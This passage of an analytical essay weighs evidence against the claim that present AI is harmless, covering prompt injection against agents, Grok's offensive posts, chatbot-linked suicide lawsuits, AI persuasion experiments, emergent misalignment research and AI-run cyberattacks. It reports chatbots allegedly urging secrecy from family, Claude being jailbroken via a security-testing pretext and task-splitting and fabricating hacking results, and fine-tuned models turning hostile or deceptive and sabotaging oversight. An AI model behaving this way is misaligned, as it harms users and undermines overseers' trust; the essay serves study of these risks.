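An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. Rescorla points out that ordinary software mostly follows rules its programmers wrote, but a model is trained, and its developers cannot reliably predict how it will respond to new input, even input that closely resembles its training examples. The same request can produce different results each time. For the same reasons, a model that ignores a hostile email in testing may follow the instructions in a similar one later.

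### One system, two jobs

A hypothetical AI system is good at routine office work but easily misled. A company at first gives it only a social media account. In a year, strangers send it 10,000 messages meant to mislead it, and one in every thousand works. The company deletes the ten embarrassing posts that result and apologises, much as Microsoft did.

The company then connects the same system to its email and lets it pay invoices of up to $5,000. If it is just as easy to mislead and receives as many hostile messages, the ten successes could now cost $50,000. The emails may also contain private details about customers, who never chose to trust the system. The model is unchanged, and no more intelligent than when the worst it could do was insult someone.

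Suppose the developer then releases a version that is ten times harder to mislead, and the company responds by raising the payment limit to $500,000. On average, only one attack a year now succeeds, but it can cost ten times as much as the previous ten combined. The possible loss depends on the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the damage each success can do, and better models reduce only the share that succeed. The number of attempts would probably rise too, because a system that can move half a million dollars is a more valuable target for thieves than a chatbot.

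The figures are invented, and a sensible company would notice a stolen $500,000 and lower the limit. But the example shows what is wrong with the inference from Tay. A system that is easy to mislead can't reliably tell its owner's wishes from a stranger's, but that is little evidence of how well it carries out an instruction it has accepted. A bookkeeper who falls for a forged invoice may be excellent at bookkeeping, and the money goes out promptly because of that skill. A clumsier agent would be safer if it couldn't work the payment software, because it couldn't send the money.

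The sceptical inference is much stronger for takeover scenarios. If strangers can redirect a system with a paragraph of text, so can the people trying to stop it from taking control. As long as prompt injection works, it is some evidence against the most extreme fears about present agents, although it would be odd to rely on a security flaw for protection. The same flaw increases the risk of lesser but serious harm, because attackers can use it to make a company's own agent act against the company and its customers.

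A sceptic could also doubt that access will grow. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist at Google DeepMind, warned that developers would have to limit where they use such models if it remained trivial to make them misbehave. The University of Edinburgh's *Why AI is still a fragile and vulnerable technology* quotes him to support a careful version of premise 2, that the immediate risk comes from people who exploit AI's limitations and not from superintelligent robots. If companies keep AI systems away from anything important because the systems are fragile, the systems can do less harm.

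Some companies surely will hold back until the flaw is fixed, but others have not waited. Rescorla describes products on sale that operate a user's web browser as if the user were at the keyboard, or that read and edit files on the user's computer. Companies have an incentive to deploy agents despite the flaw, because they get all the savings in staff time, while some of the losses from a leak fall on the people whose data they held.

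### Is this ordinary computer security?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that it is nothing new. Criminals have been tricking employees with false emails for decades, and all software has security flaws. Businesses manage these risks with payment limits, second signatures, activity logs and insurance. On this view, a company that connects an easily tricked agent to its bank account has made an ordinary security mistake and should hire a security engineer to fix it.

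Much of this reply is right. Computer security has long held that a program should have only the access its job requires, which limits the damage a model can do. In the imaginary company, requiring a person to approve every payment to a new account would prevent most of the thefts, however easy the model was to manipulate. Prompt injection also requires only an attacker and a system that follows the wrong instructions, not a machine with its own goals, so it isn't evidence that AI might wipe out humanity.

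Security flaws are harder to fix in a language model than in ordinary software. An engineer who finds a flaw in an ordinary program can usually correct the faulty code and check that the fix works. When a language model obeys a hostile email, there is no single faulty line to correct. Developers can train the model to resist attacks they know about, but they can't be sure how it will respond to new ones.

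The comparison with employees is also imperfect. A forged letter that fools a clerk at one company may not fool a clerk at another, but a thousand companies that use the same model share its weaknesses. Any improvement to the model would reach all of them, though until then one successful trick could work in many places. Strict limits are also less practical than they seem, because companies buy agents to save their staff work. If a person has to approve everything an agent does, much of that saving disappears, and managers will be tempted to loosen the rules.

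Even if the reply were entirely right, it would not support the conclusion of the sceptical argument. Computer security is work to prevent harm, and organisations do it before an attack because cleaning up afterwards costs more. If prompt injection is an ordinary security problem, then engineers should be protecting people from the failures of present AI systems now. Rescorla recommends the same limits even for agents that no attacker can reach, because those agents are still unpredictable enough to do damage.

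## Whether the harm lies in what AI says

Premise 3 reduces AI's own bad behaviour to offensive text. That is only one of four kinds of harmful behaviour, which differ in what has to happen between the output and the harm:

| Kind of behaviour | How the harm comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text that offends | Someone reads it | A chatbot posts racist abuse |
| Text that gives dangerous help | Someone follows it | A model explains how to grow a dangerous virus |
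| Conversation that changes what a person believes or does | The person acts on the new belief, or suffers from it | A chatbot feeds a user's delusion |
| Action through tools | The system does the damage directly | Agents break into Hugging Face |

The view that AI's harm lies in offensive outputs covers only the first kind. It fit the chatbots of Tay's time, which had no tools, knew too little to help with a weapon and rarely conversed well enough to change anyone's mind. In Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, says that language-model incidents before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 were one case of hate speech after another. Offensive posts were also the easiest failures to notice, because anyone could screenshot a racist tweet, whereas a harmful private conversation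 may come to light only if a relative later searches a phone.

### Grok's posts of July 2025

Chatbots still produce offensive text. On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted stereotypes about Jews. It also claimed that a woman in a screenshot had celebrated the deaths of children in the recent Texas floods, and it tagged an apparently unrelated X account. The screenshot seems to come from a video that had been on TikTok since 2021, Michigan Public reported.

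Users goaded Grok as others had goaded Tay, but some of the posts came without prompting, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI blamed an update that had put old lines back into Grok's system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a chatbot before any conversation starts. The lines told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its replies engaging. xAI said this made Grok echo whatever hate speech was already in a thread. The update was live for 16 hours.

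Not everyone accepted this account. Michigan Public pointed to a different instruction, which told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. xAI removed it that Tuesday, but The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reproduces a revised prompt with a similar line. The Decoder attributes the whole affair to Musk's efforts to build his politics into the model. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) says that Grok's training and the material it collects probably contributed too. These explanations are compatible, because an instruction to be provocative can only bring out what a model has already learned.

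The posts fit premise 3 well, apart from the false accusation, which could have put a stranger in danger. They were vile, and Turkey blocked some access to Grok over them, but they fall far short of death, injury or major damage. They fit premise 2 less well than Tay's did, because much of the corruption came from Grok's own developer.

### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

The most serious claims about chatbots concern private conversations that may contain nothing offensive. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon began to discuss suicidal thoughts with it. His parents call ChatGPT a defective product that gave detailed instructions for suicide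 to a minor.

Orlins, a public defender who takes the family's side, cites some figures from their complaint in the newsletter *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*. The parents say the chatbot brought up suicide six times as often as their son did and urged him to hide his plans from his family. They also say OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, while the conversations continued.

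OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused the death. It blamed Raine's "misuse" of the product, whose terms forbid users to ask for advice about suicide. It said Raine had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11 and that people he trusted had ignored his calls for help. The company also said that ChatGPT pointed him to crisis resources more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards by saying he was working on a fictional character. It accuses his parents of quoting the chats selectively, which outsiders can't check because the logs are under seal. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Raine had used the chatbot in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

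More lawsuits have followed. Seven more families sued OpenAI in California in November 2025, four over suicides and three over delusions that ended in psychiatric hospital care. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports that by mid-2026 another mother had sued over her daughter's suicide. On 16 October 2026 the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in San Francisco. Two are by people who say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). The plaintiffs' claims remain allegations until a court has tested them.

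The remaining suit concerns the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, in April 2026. His parents say he had no history of mental illness and had used ChatGPT for homework and hobbies for nearly three years. In January he asked it whether Stoicism was a cult. Over the next three months, they allege, it steered him from Marcus Aurelius to Nietzsche and nihilism. Twenty-three days before he died, he asked it directly about ending his life, and nobody alerted the family, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If that is what happened, a filter for offensive language would have blocked little of the discussion of Nietzsche.

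Like premise 2, OpenAI's defence blames the person who used the tool. That makes sense when a criminal uses a model against somebody else, but here the person accused of misuse is also the one who died, so there is no separate wrongdoer to guard against. His earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to how much ChatGPT contributed, but they don't settle the question, because a person already at risk can still be harmed further.

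### What OpenAI's estimate can show

Individual cases don't tell us how common such conversations are. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published in October of that year, estimated that about 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Raicu, in *About chatbot psychosis*, notes that Altman had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. Together these give:

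0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives the same total. The figure estimates how many people in apparent distress were talking to ChatGPT, not how many it harmed. Among 800 million people, a great many would think about suicide in any week even if chatbots did not exist, and some probably turn to a chatbot because they are already in trouble.

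To establish causation, researchers would have to know how the same people would have fared without the chatbot. If its replies raised the chance of a suicide attempt by 1 in 10,000 across 1.2 million people, there would be 120 more attempts, and if they lowered it by the same amount, there would be 120 fewer. OpenAI's estimate of 0.15 per cent would be the same in both cases.

The estimated number is also uncertain. OpenAI warns that it may change significantly, and that it has to accept some false alarms to avoid missing too many people. Even a very accurate detector can produce many false alarms when what it detects is rare. If 0.1 per cent of 800 million users were planning suicide, and a detector caught 90 per cent of them but wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of everyone else, it would flag 720,000 people correctly and about 800,000 by mistake.

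OpenAI can better measure how its models reply. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automated grader found that 91 per cent of the updated GPT-5's replies met OpenAI's standards, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. Clinicians counted 52 per cent fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI ran these tests on its own product. It also chose hard cases, so the remaining 9 per cent is not the failure rate in ordinary use. Still, the improvement shows that how a model responds to a person in crisis depends on how its developer trains it as well as on the user.

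### How well AI persuades

Researchers can't observe how a person's life would have gone without the chatbot, but they can randomly assign people to conversations and compare what happens. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, did this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They ran the experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 and registered their plans in advance.

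In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with either a human or an AI system that was trying to persuade them, without knowing which, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The effect of a persuader is the extra shift in opinion compared with that group. These were the results for the humans, in points on the scale:

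| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them came back for about eight hours of coaching. During it, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations, but they were still 4.1 points behind it afterwards.

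The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

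The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again in September 2026, after a median of ten months, and the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered. The human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect on opinions, and neither they nor the AI still had one on donations. A sceptic can fairly say that 1.9 points on a policy question is not a serious harm. The participants were also paid volunteers who talked to strangers, and campaigners will rarely get 14 minutes of a voter's attention. Friends, doctors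 or people speaking face to face might do better against AI than the debaters did.

The study is strong evidence that a chatbot without tools can change minds, but weak evidence about the suicide cases. It tested single conversations about public policy with people who had signed up for a survey, whereas the lawsuits concern teenagers who talked with chatbots about their own lives for months. Repeated conversations could make the effects last or make people stop listening. A fraudster may not need lasting effects, because a victim has to believe the story only until the payment goes through.

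### How a narrow flaw can spread

Offensive text may also matter for what it reveals about the model behind it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. It expressed willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world, although the examples contained nothing of the kind. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

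The hostile answers were a minority. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20 per cent on eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. The fairer figure is the 6 per cent rate on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that models trained on secure code did not become hostile, and neither did models trained on insecure code written for a harmless educational purpose. These two controls rule out fine-tuning in general and the faulty code itself as the cause. The hostility seems to have arisen because the assistant in the training examples slipped flaws to a user who had not asked for them. The model may have become more like a character who would do that.

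*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) supports this idea. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice made the model broadly hostile or unethical, while the matching sets of good advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity they labelled a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

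Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did similar experiments on four open models, whose internals anyone can inspect. They searched a million web documents for the likely origin of such patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. On this account, a model learns how villains talk from its training text, and narrow training on bad behaviour can make it talk that way in all contexts. But a model in this state can still refuse direct requests for harmful help, according to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026).

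### When hostile text is a symptom

Many models do not show this effect consistently. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each. Only two became consistently more hostile after the insecure code. In most of the runs where the problem appeared, stopping training early would have prevented it, and the model would still have learned at least 90 per cent of the intended task. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. That is reassuring for careful developers, but it gives little support to the view that AI is too weak to worry about, since the two affected models were among the largest tested.

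Some of the hostile text may be closer to noise than to a new character. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) put each of 175 clear questions to several models 20 times. Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the same position all 20 times on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code was much less consistent, and gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Another, trained on facts that match Hitler's biography, would answer "Hitler" when users asked who it was, but was just as likely to do so when they asked who they themselves were, which looks more like repeating a learned word than taking on Hitler's character and aims.

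The insecure-code model also lost 16 points on a test of school mathematics, so some of its strange behaviour may come from general damage to the model. Adding ordinary material to the training data helps. Graham and colleagues used this method to restore normal consistency in models trained on politically slanted answers about economics. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), where ordinary chat made up half of the training data, only one of six models showed significant emergent misalignment, at 18 per cent.

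Inconsistent answers can still hurt someone. The insecure-code model gave conflicting answers about a medical emergency, so a person who asked only once could get the wrong one. But a model that keeps contradicting itself is unlikely to pursue a hidden plan, so these experiments are stronger evidence of unreliable behaviour than of takeover risk.

Harmless answers can also be misleading about a model's safety. Wang and colleagues reported that about 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the hostility caused by training on insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that after 10,000 examples of good behaviour, misaligned versions of GPT-4o did much better on the standard questions but still gave an occasional hostile answer when the prompt resembled their original training on code. A developer who looked only at the standard questions would have missed those answers. In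 the OpenAI experiments, models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks did not become broadly hostile, but they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, which are worse faults in an agent than rudeness.

A single overall rate of bad answers is a crude measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with nearly the same overall rate can differ greatly in which bad behaviours they show, and that results depend on which model does the grading. One hostile reply that a user tried to provoke is weak evidence of a wider change in the model. The evidence is stronger when hostile text appears without provocation on unrelated subjects, recurs when the question is repeated, and is absent from a control model that had similar training without the flaw.

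By that standard, Grok's posts look more like the result of bad instructions than of a change in the model. Many of them echoed what users had written, and xAI says it traced the behaviour to particular lines in the prompt. But xAI has published little about how it trained Grok, as The Decoder points out, so outsiders can't run the comparison that would settle the question.

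## What people can do with present AI in cyberattacks and biology

Cyberattacks and biological weapons are the two main tests of premise 1, the claim that present AI is not capable of serious harm. In both fields, a few highly skilled people could do great damage, but most people who might want to don't know how. The premise is false if AI already supplies enough of the missing skill or labour to change that.

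### What AI adds to an attacker

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they had before. It can be measured as the ratio of the new chance to the old one or as the difference between them. Suppose AI raises an amateur's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 and an expert's from 50 to 60 per cent. The ratio is 3 for the amateur and only 1.2 for the expert, but over 1,000 attempts by each group, AI adds 2 successes for amateurs and 100 for experts.

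A chatbot that correctly explains a dangerous procedure adds almost nothing if a web search brings up the same explanation, so sceptics are right to ask whether the information is already in a library. But even a chatbot that gets most things wrong may add a lot if it helps someone with the one step that had stopped them.

The baseline also depends on the attacker. An amateur already has search engines and online videos, while an intelligence service has trained hackers. AI may hardly change the service's chance of getting into any one network, but if it lets the same staff attack ten times as many networks in a month, their chance of getting into at least one goes up a lot.

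### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* disclosed that hackers had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic noticed the hackers in mid-September and believes that the Chinese state sponsors them. The group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the hackers got into "a handful" of them.

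People chose the targets and decided which stolen data to keep, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours looking for a weakness and working out how to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the hackers told it they worked for security firms and were testing clients' defences. They also split each attack into small jobs that looked innocent on their own.

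If people did only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same staff could in theory run five to ten times as many attacks. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the hackers had to check everything. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The hackers used mostly ordinary open-source security programs, and built their own software to let Claude operate them.

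Outsiders have good reasons to be cautious about this account. Anthropic named no victims, and its report contains none of the technical traces that other security firms could look for on their own networks. It also gives no evidence for the link to China. Anthropic estimated the figure of 80 to 90 per cent from the pace and pattern of requests, and readers cannot check it. The company also sells Claude to defenders and recommends AI for defence in the same report, so an account of Claude's hacking skill is partly good publicity. But the report also includes the fabricated results, which a company that only wanted to impress customers would probably have left out.

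The campaign is good evidence that AI can do most of the labour in a real attack. But even if every detail is right, we can learn little from it about uplift, because Anthropic describes a professional group with plenty of resources, which might have broken into the same organisations without Claude.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

A year later, several security companies that do not make Claude described the same division of labour. Much of what they found involves ARTEX, an open-source program for testing the security of computer networks, which a developer known as Autumn-27 released in July 2026. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, the user connects an AI model from another company and names a target and an objective in ordinary language, and ARTEX then breaks the objective into tasks for several agents. Criminals can use it to attack other people's networks in the same way that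 a company can use it to test its own.

The attacks that most worried the public hit South Korean financial firms in early October. Within days, seven firms reported leaks, including three of the country's largest banks. The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026) reports that the leaks affected more than 67,000 people. The stolen data included names, resident registration numbers, incomes and loan limits. The three banks had together spent nearly 124 billion won ($92 million) on information security the year before. The attackers avoided the banks' core networks and probed systems that employees, contractors and loan agents use.

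Investigators found traces of ARTEX on a server they thought the attackers had used, and an official told the news agency AFP that its use was "highly likely". But Mint's *South Korea bank hacks* noted that the authorities had not established that AI carried out the attacks. The evidence has since become stronger. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that the security company CrowdStrike also found that the attacker had used ARTEX, and thinks the attacker was probably one person based in China. The FBI included the case in an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. It is still unclear how much of the work AI did.

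This case is near the low end of serious harm. It affected many people, but the head of South Korea's financial regulator saw no sign that the attackers had obtained data they could use directly for payments. The main danger for the victims is a phone call from a fraudster who knows their income and how much they can borrow. Still, one person did a lot of damage if CrowdStrike is right that a single attacker attacked seven firms in quick succession.

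On 17 October a Chinese-linked espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda began a much broader campaign. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days, using a single ARTEX controller. The targets included foreign ministries, telecom providers and American defence and semiconductor companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group broke into nine of them and installed a hidden way back in. The total may be higher, because CrowdStrike can confirm only the break-ins it has evidence of.

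Vapor Panda's agents still relied on a human operator, who stepped in at decision points with instructions in Chinese. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent security keys from 2022 that the victim had probably never replaced. The security company Kaspersky described a smaller campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, in which a person broke in by hand and then did nothing for two weeks. After the intruder installed an AI-directed program, gaining control of the network's main administrator accounts took three to four days.

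In its alert, the FBI says that attackers have used ARTEX since at least August, and that some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. It also warns that people with minimal expertise can now carry out sophisticated attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. This warning is the FBI's assessment, and nobody has measured the uplift by comparing amateurs who had ARTEX with amateurs who had only the older tools.

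Some reported numbers sound worse than they are. The alert mentions more than 2,250 customer organisations in connection with an attack on ConnectWise, a backup service. That figure counts attempted sign-ins, not confirmed break-ins, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks, Hospitals*. The alert also lists healthcare among the targets but names no hospital that attackers are known to have breached with ARTEX.

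More troubling, most of these attackers did not use the strongest models. On the ARTEX systems the FBI studied, Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, which showed no observable guardrails when users presented an attack as a security test. An American developer can train its own model to refuse, but that has no effect on other developers' models. Withdrawing the tool did not help much either. Autumn-27 took ARTEX off the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but copies still circulate, and in early November the security company Check Point found 1,608 ARTEX systems that anyone could reach over the internet, though some may belong to legitimate testers.

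According to iTnews, Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group said there was no evidence yet of AI hacking with no person involved. AI agents may also still exaggerate what they have achieved. Amazon recorded what appeared to be ARTEX agents on decoy systems it had set up to attract attackers, but could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere.

Physical infrastructure would be a more dangerous target than bank records. In August 2026, several American agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, warned about attacks on Siemens controllers, the small computers that run industrial machinery. According to PC Gamer's *This is not a theoretical risk—it is an active threat*, the attackers were using AI-generated scripts disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. The agencies described reconnaissance and preparation, which are concerning but don't show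 that AI has helped anyone wreck a factory.

### A network with nobody defending it

Real attacks are hard to study because victims say little about them and nobody counts the failed attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) avoids this problem by building networks for AI models to attack. One of them, called The Last Ones, simulates a company's network. Taking full control of it requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

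In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports. AISI published results for a newer version in May:

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | not completed |
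| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not completed |

With only ten attempts each, the rise from three successes to six could be partly luck. The success on Cooling Tower, a simulated network that includes industrial control systems, is better evidence of progress because no model had completed it before. OpenAI's model also matched the earlier result, which makes it less likely that one company had happened to train on something similar.

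The simulated networks are easier to attack than many real ones. They are small, and the model starts with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. They have no active security staff or defensive software, and the model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it is inside, but that nobody can yet say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

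The test also makes the models look weaker than they are, because AISI limited how much text a model could process in each attempt, and the results were still improving when the models reached the limit. An attacker who can spend more and try again after a failure could get better results.

The threat therefore depends a great deal on how many real organisations resemble the test. Big banks mostly don't, but parts of them might. The FBI found ARTEX particularly effective against supplier portals, old services and other systems that get little attention, which is also where the Korean attackers looked for a way in. Alarms don't always stop an attack, either. The FBI says ARTEX creates a lot of detectable activity on a network but works so fast that defenders have little time to respond.

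AISI also measures a time horizon for hacking, using the method METR uses for software. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the length would grow almost sixfold in a year. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than the trend, but the curve is not a forecast. The task set contains only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of them, so it can no longer measure their limits.

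This trend casts doubt on the sceptical argument's unstated assumption that systems will stay too weak for about three years. In hacking, a few more doublings might be enough to make that assumption false, if progress on the test carries over to networks with defenders.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

Under a policy called the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI grades its models on how much harm they could do in several fields. It won't release a model that reaches the High level until it has reduced the risks enough. For a model at the Critical level, the policy also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

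In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and turn them into working attacks without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when someone gives it only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. Its earlier models had reached only High. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra was Critical.

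OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the AI model Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in one widely used piece of browser software. Astra did far better on this test than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work with experts, Astra found ways to take over a computer through a well-protected browser and to gain full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

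This is impressive, but it covers only part of the definition. A browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems, and outsiders cannot see what else OpenAI looked at. The published results also mostly concern the first condition. They show that the model is very good at finding and exploiting flaws, which is only part of an attack on, say, an electricity company.

OpenAI was also rating its own product. Ng has accused AI companies of exaggerating dangers for publicity, and a rating of Critical does advertise a powerful model. But the rating also had drawbacks for OpenAI, which delayed parts of Astra's development and restricted its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The rating is also more plausible because weaker models had completed long attacks in an independent test by AISI some months earlier.

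The rating describes what Astra can do for users with special access. Ordinary users get a version that is much more likely to refuse. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests for hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. There are also further filters and monitoring. Most Astra users therefore can't easily get the capability that earned it the rating. This supports the case for safeguards, but it doesn't support premise 1, which says that the capability does not exist.

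### Are these just faster versions of old attacks?

A Bloomberg editorial, reprinted in The Korea Times as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, argues that AI hacking attacks so far have involved no "novel or otherworldly techniques", only faster or more sophisticated use of traditional methods. It concludes that they call for prudence more than panic.

Like most people who track AI-powered attacks, Adam Meyers, who runs CrowdStrike's work on hostile groups, thinks they are not necessarily a new form of attack. He told Korean reporters that organisations can still detect them if they can see what is happening on their systems and watch those systems around the clock. But he said the main threat is the increase in speed and scale, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. Vapor Panda was already a sophisticated group,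 he said, and AI has let it target hundreds of organisations at once.

Attackers can do a lot of harm without new techniques by working faster and at larger scale. Vapor Panda had nine confirmed successes in about 200 attempts. At that rate, a group with time to attack only 20 organisations would get into slightly less than one on average, while a group with enough AI agents to attack 200 would get into about nine using the same methods. When the techniques are old, defenders know what to fix, but they have to fix it sooner.

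Faster attacks may also be easier to stop, because they are more noticeable and defenders have AI too. But Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, thinks AI could give attackers a temporary lead over the next few years, since automated tools find weaknesses quickly and defences take time to adapt, according to Mediafax's account of a WIRED article. This is a notable concession from someone who thinks AI is an ordinary technology, and it differs from Ng's view in 2023 that defenders had the upper hand.

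The harm from a temporary lead would depend on how long it lasts and who is slow to adapt. Large banks are already adapting. ING's chief technology officer, Daniele Tonella, said on 2 December that frontier models are massively speeding up attacks, according to PYMNTS's *ING Warns of Massive Acceleration in AI Attacks on Banks* (2026). He also said that ING now shuts systems down at the first sign of trouble because it would rather lose a few hours of service than risk an intrusion. A school or a small supplier usually has no one on duty at night to decide whether to shut systems down.

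Sceptics can also point out that no catastrophe followed the launch of GPT-5.5, an argument that Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* discusses. GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests as Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic considered dangerous enough that it announced it alongside an initiative of more than $100 million to secure important software. The uneventful launch is fair evidence against the idea that a catastrophe follows as soon as a model reaches a certain score. But most of the damage from a new hacking tool comes later, once ordinary criminals have learned to use it, and the developers of both models had put safeguards on them.

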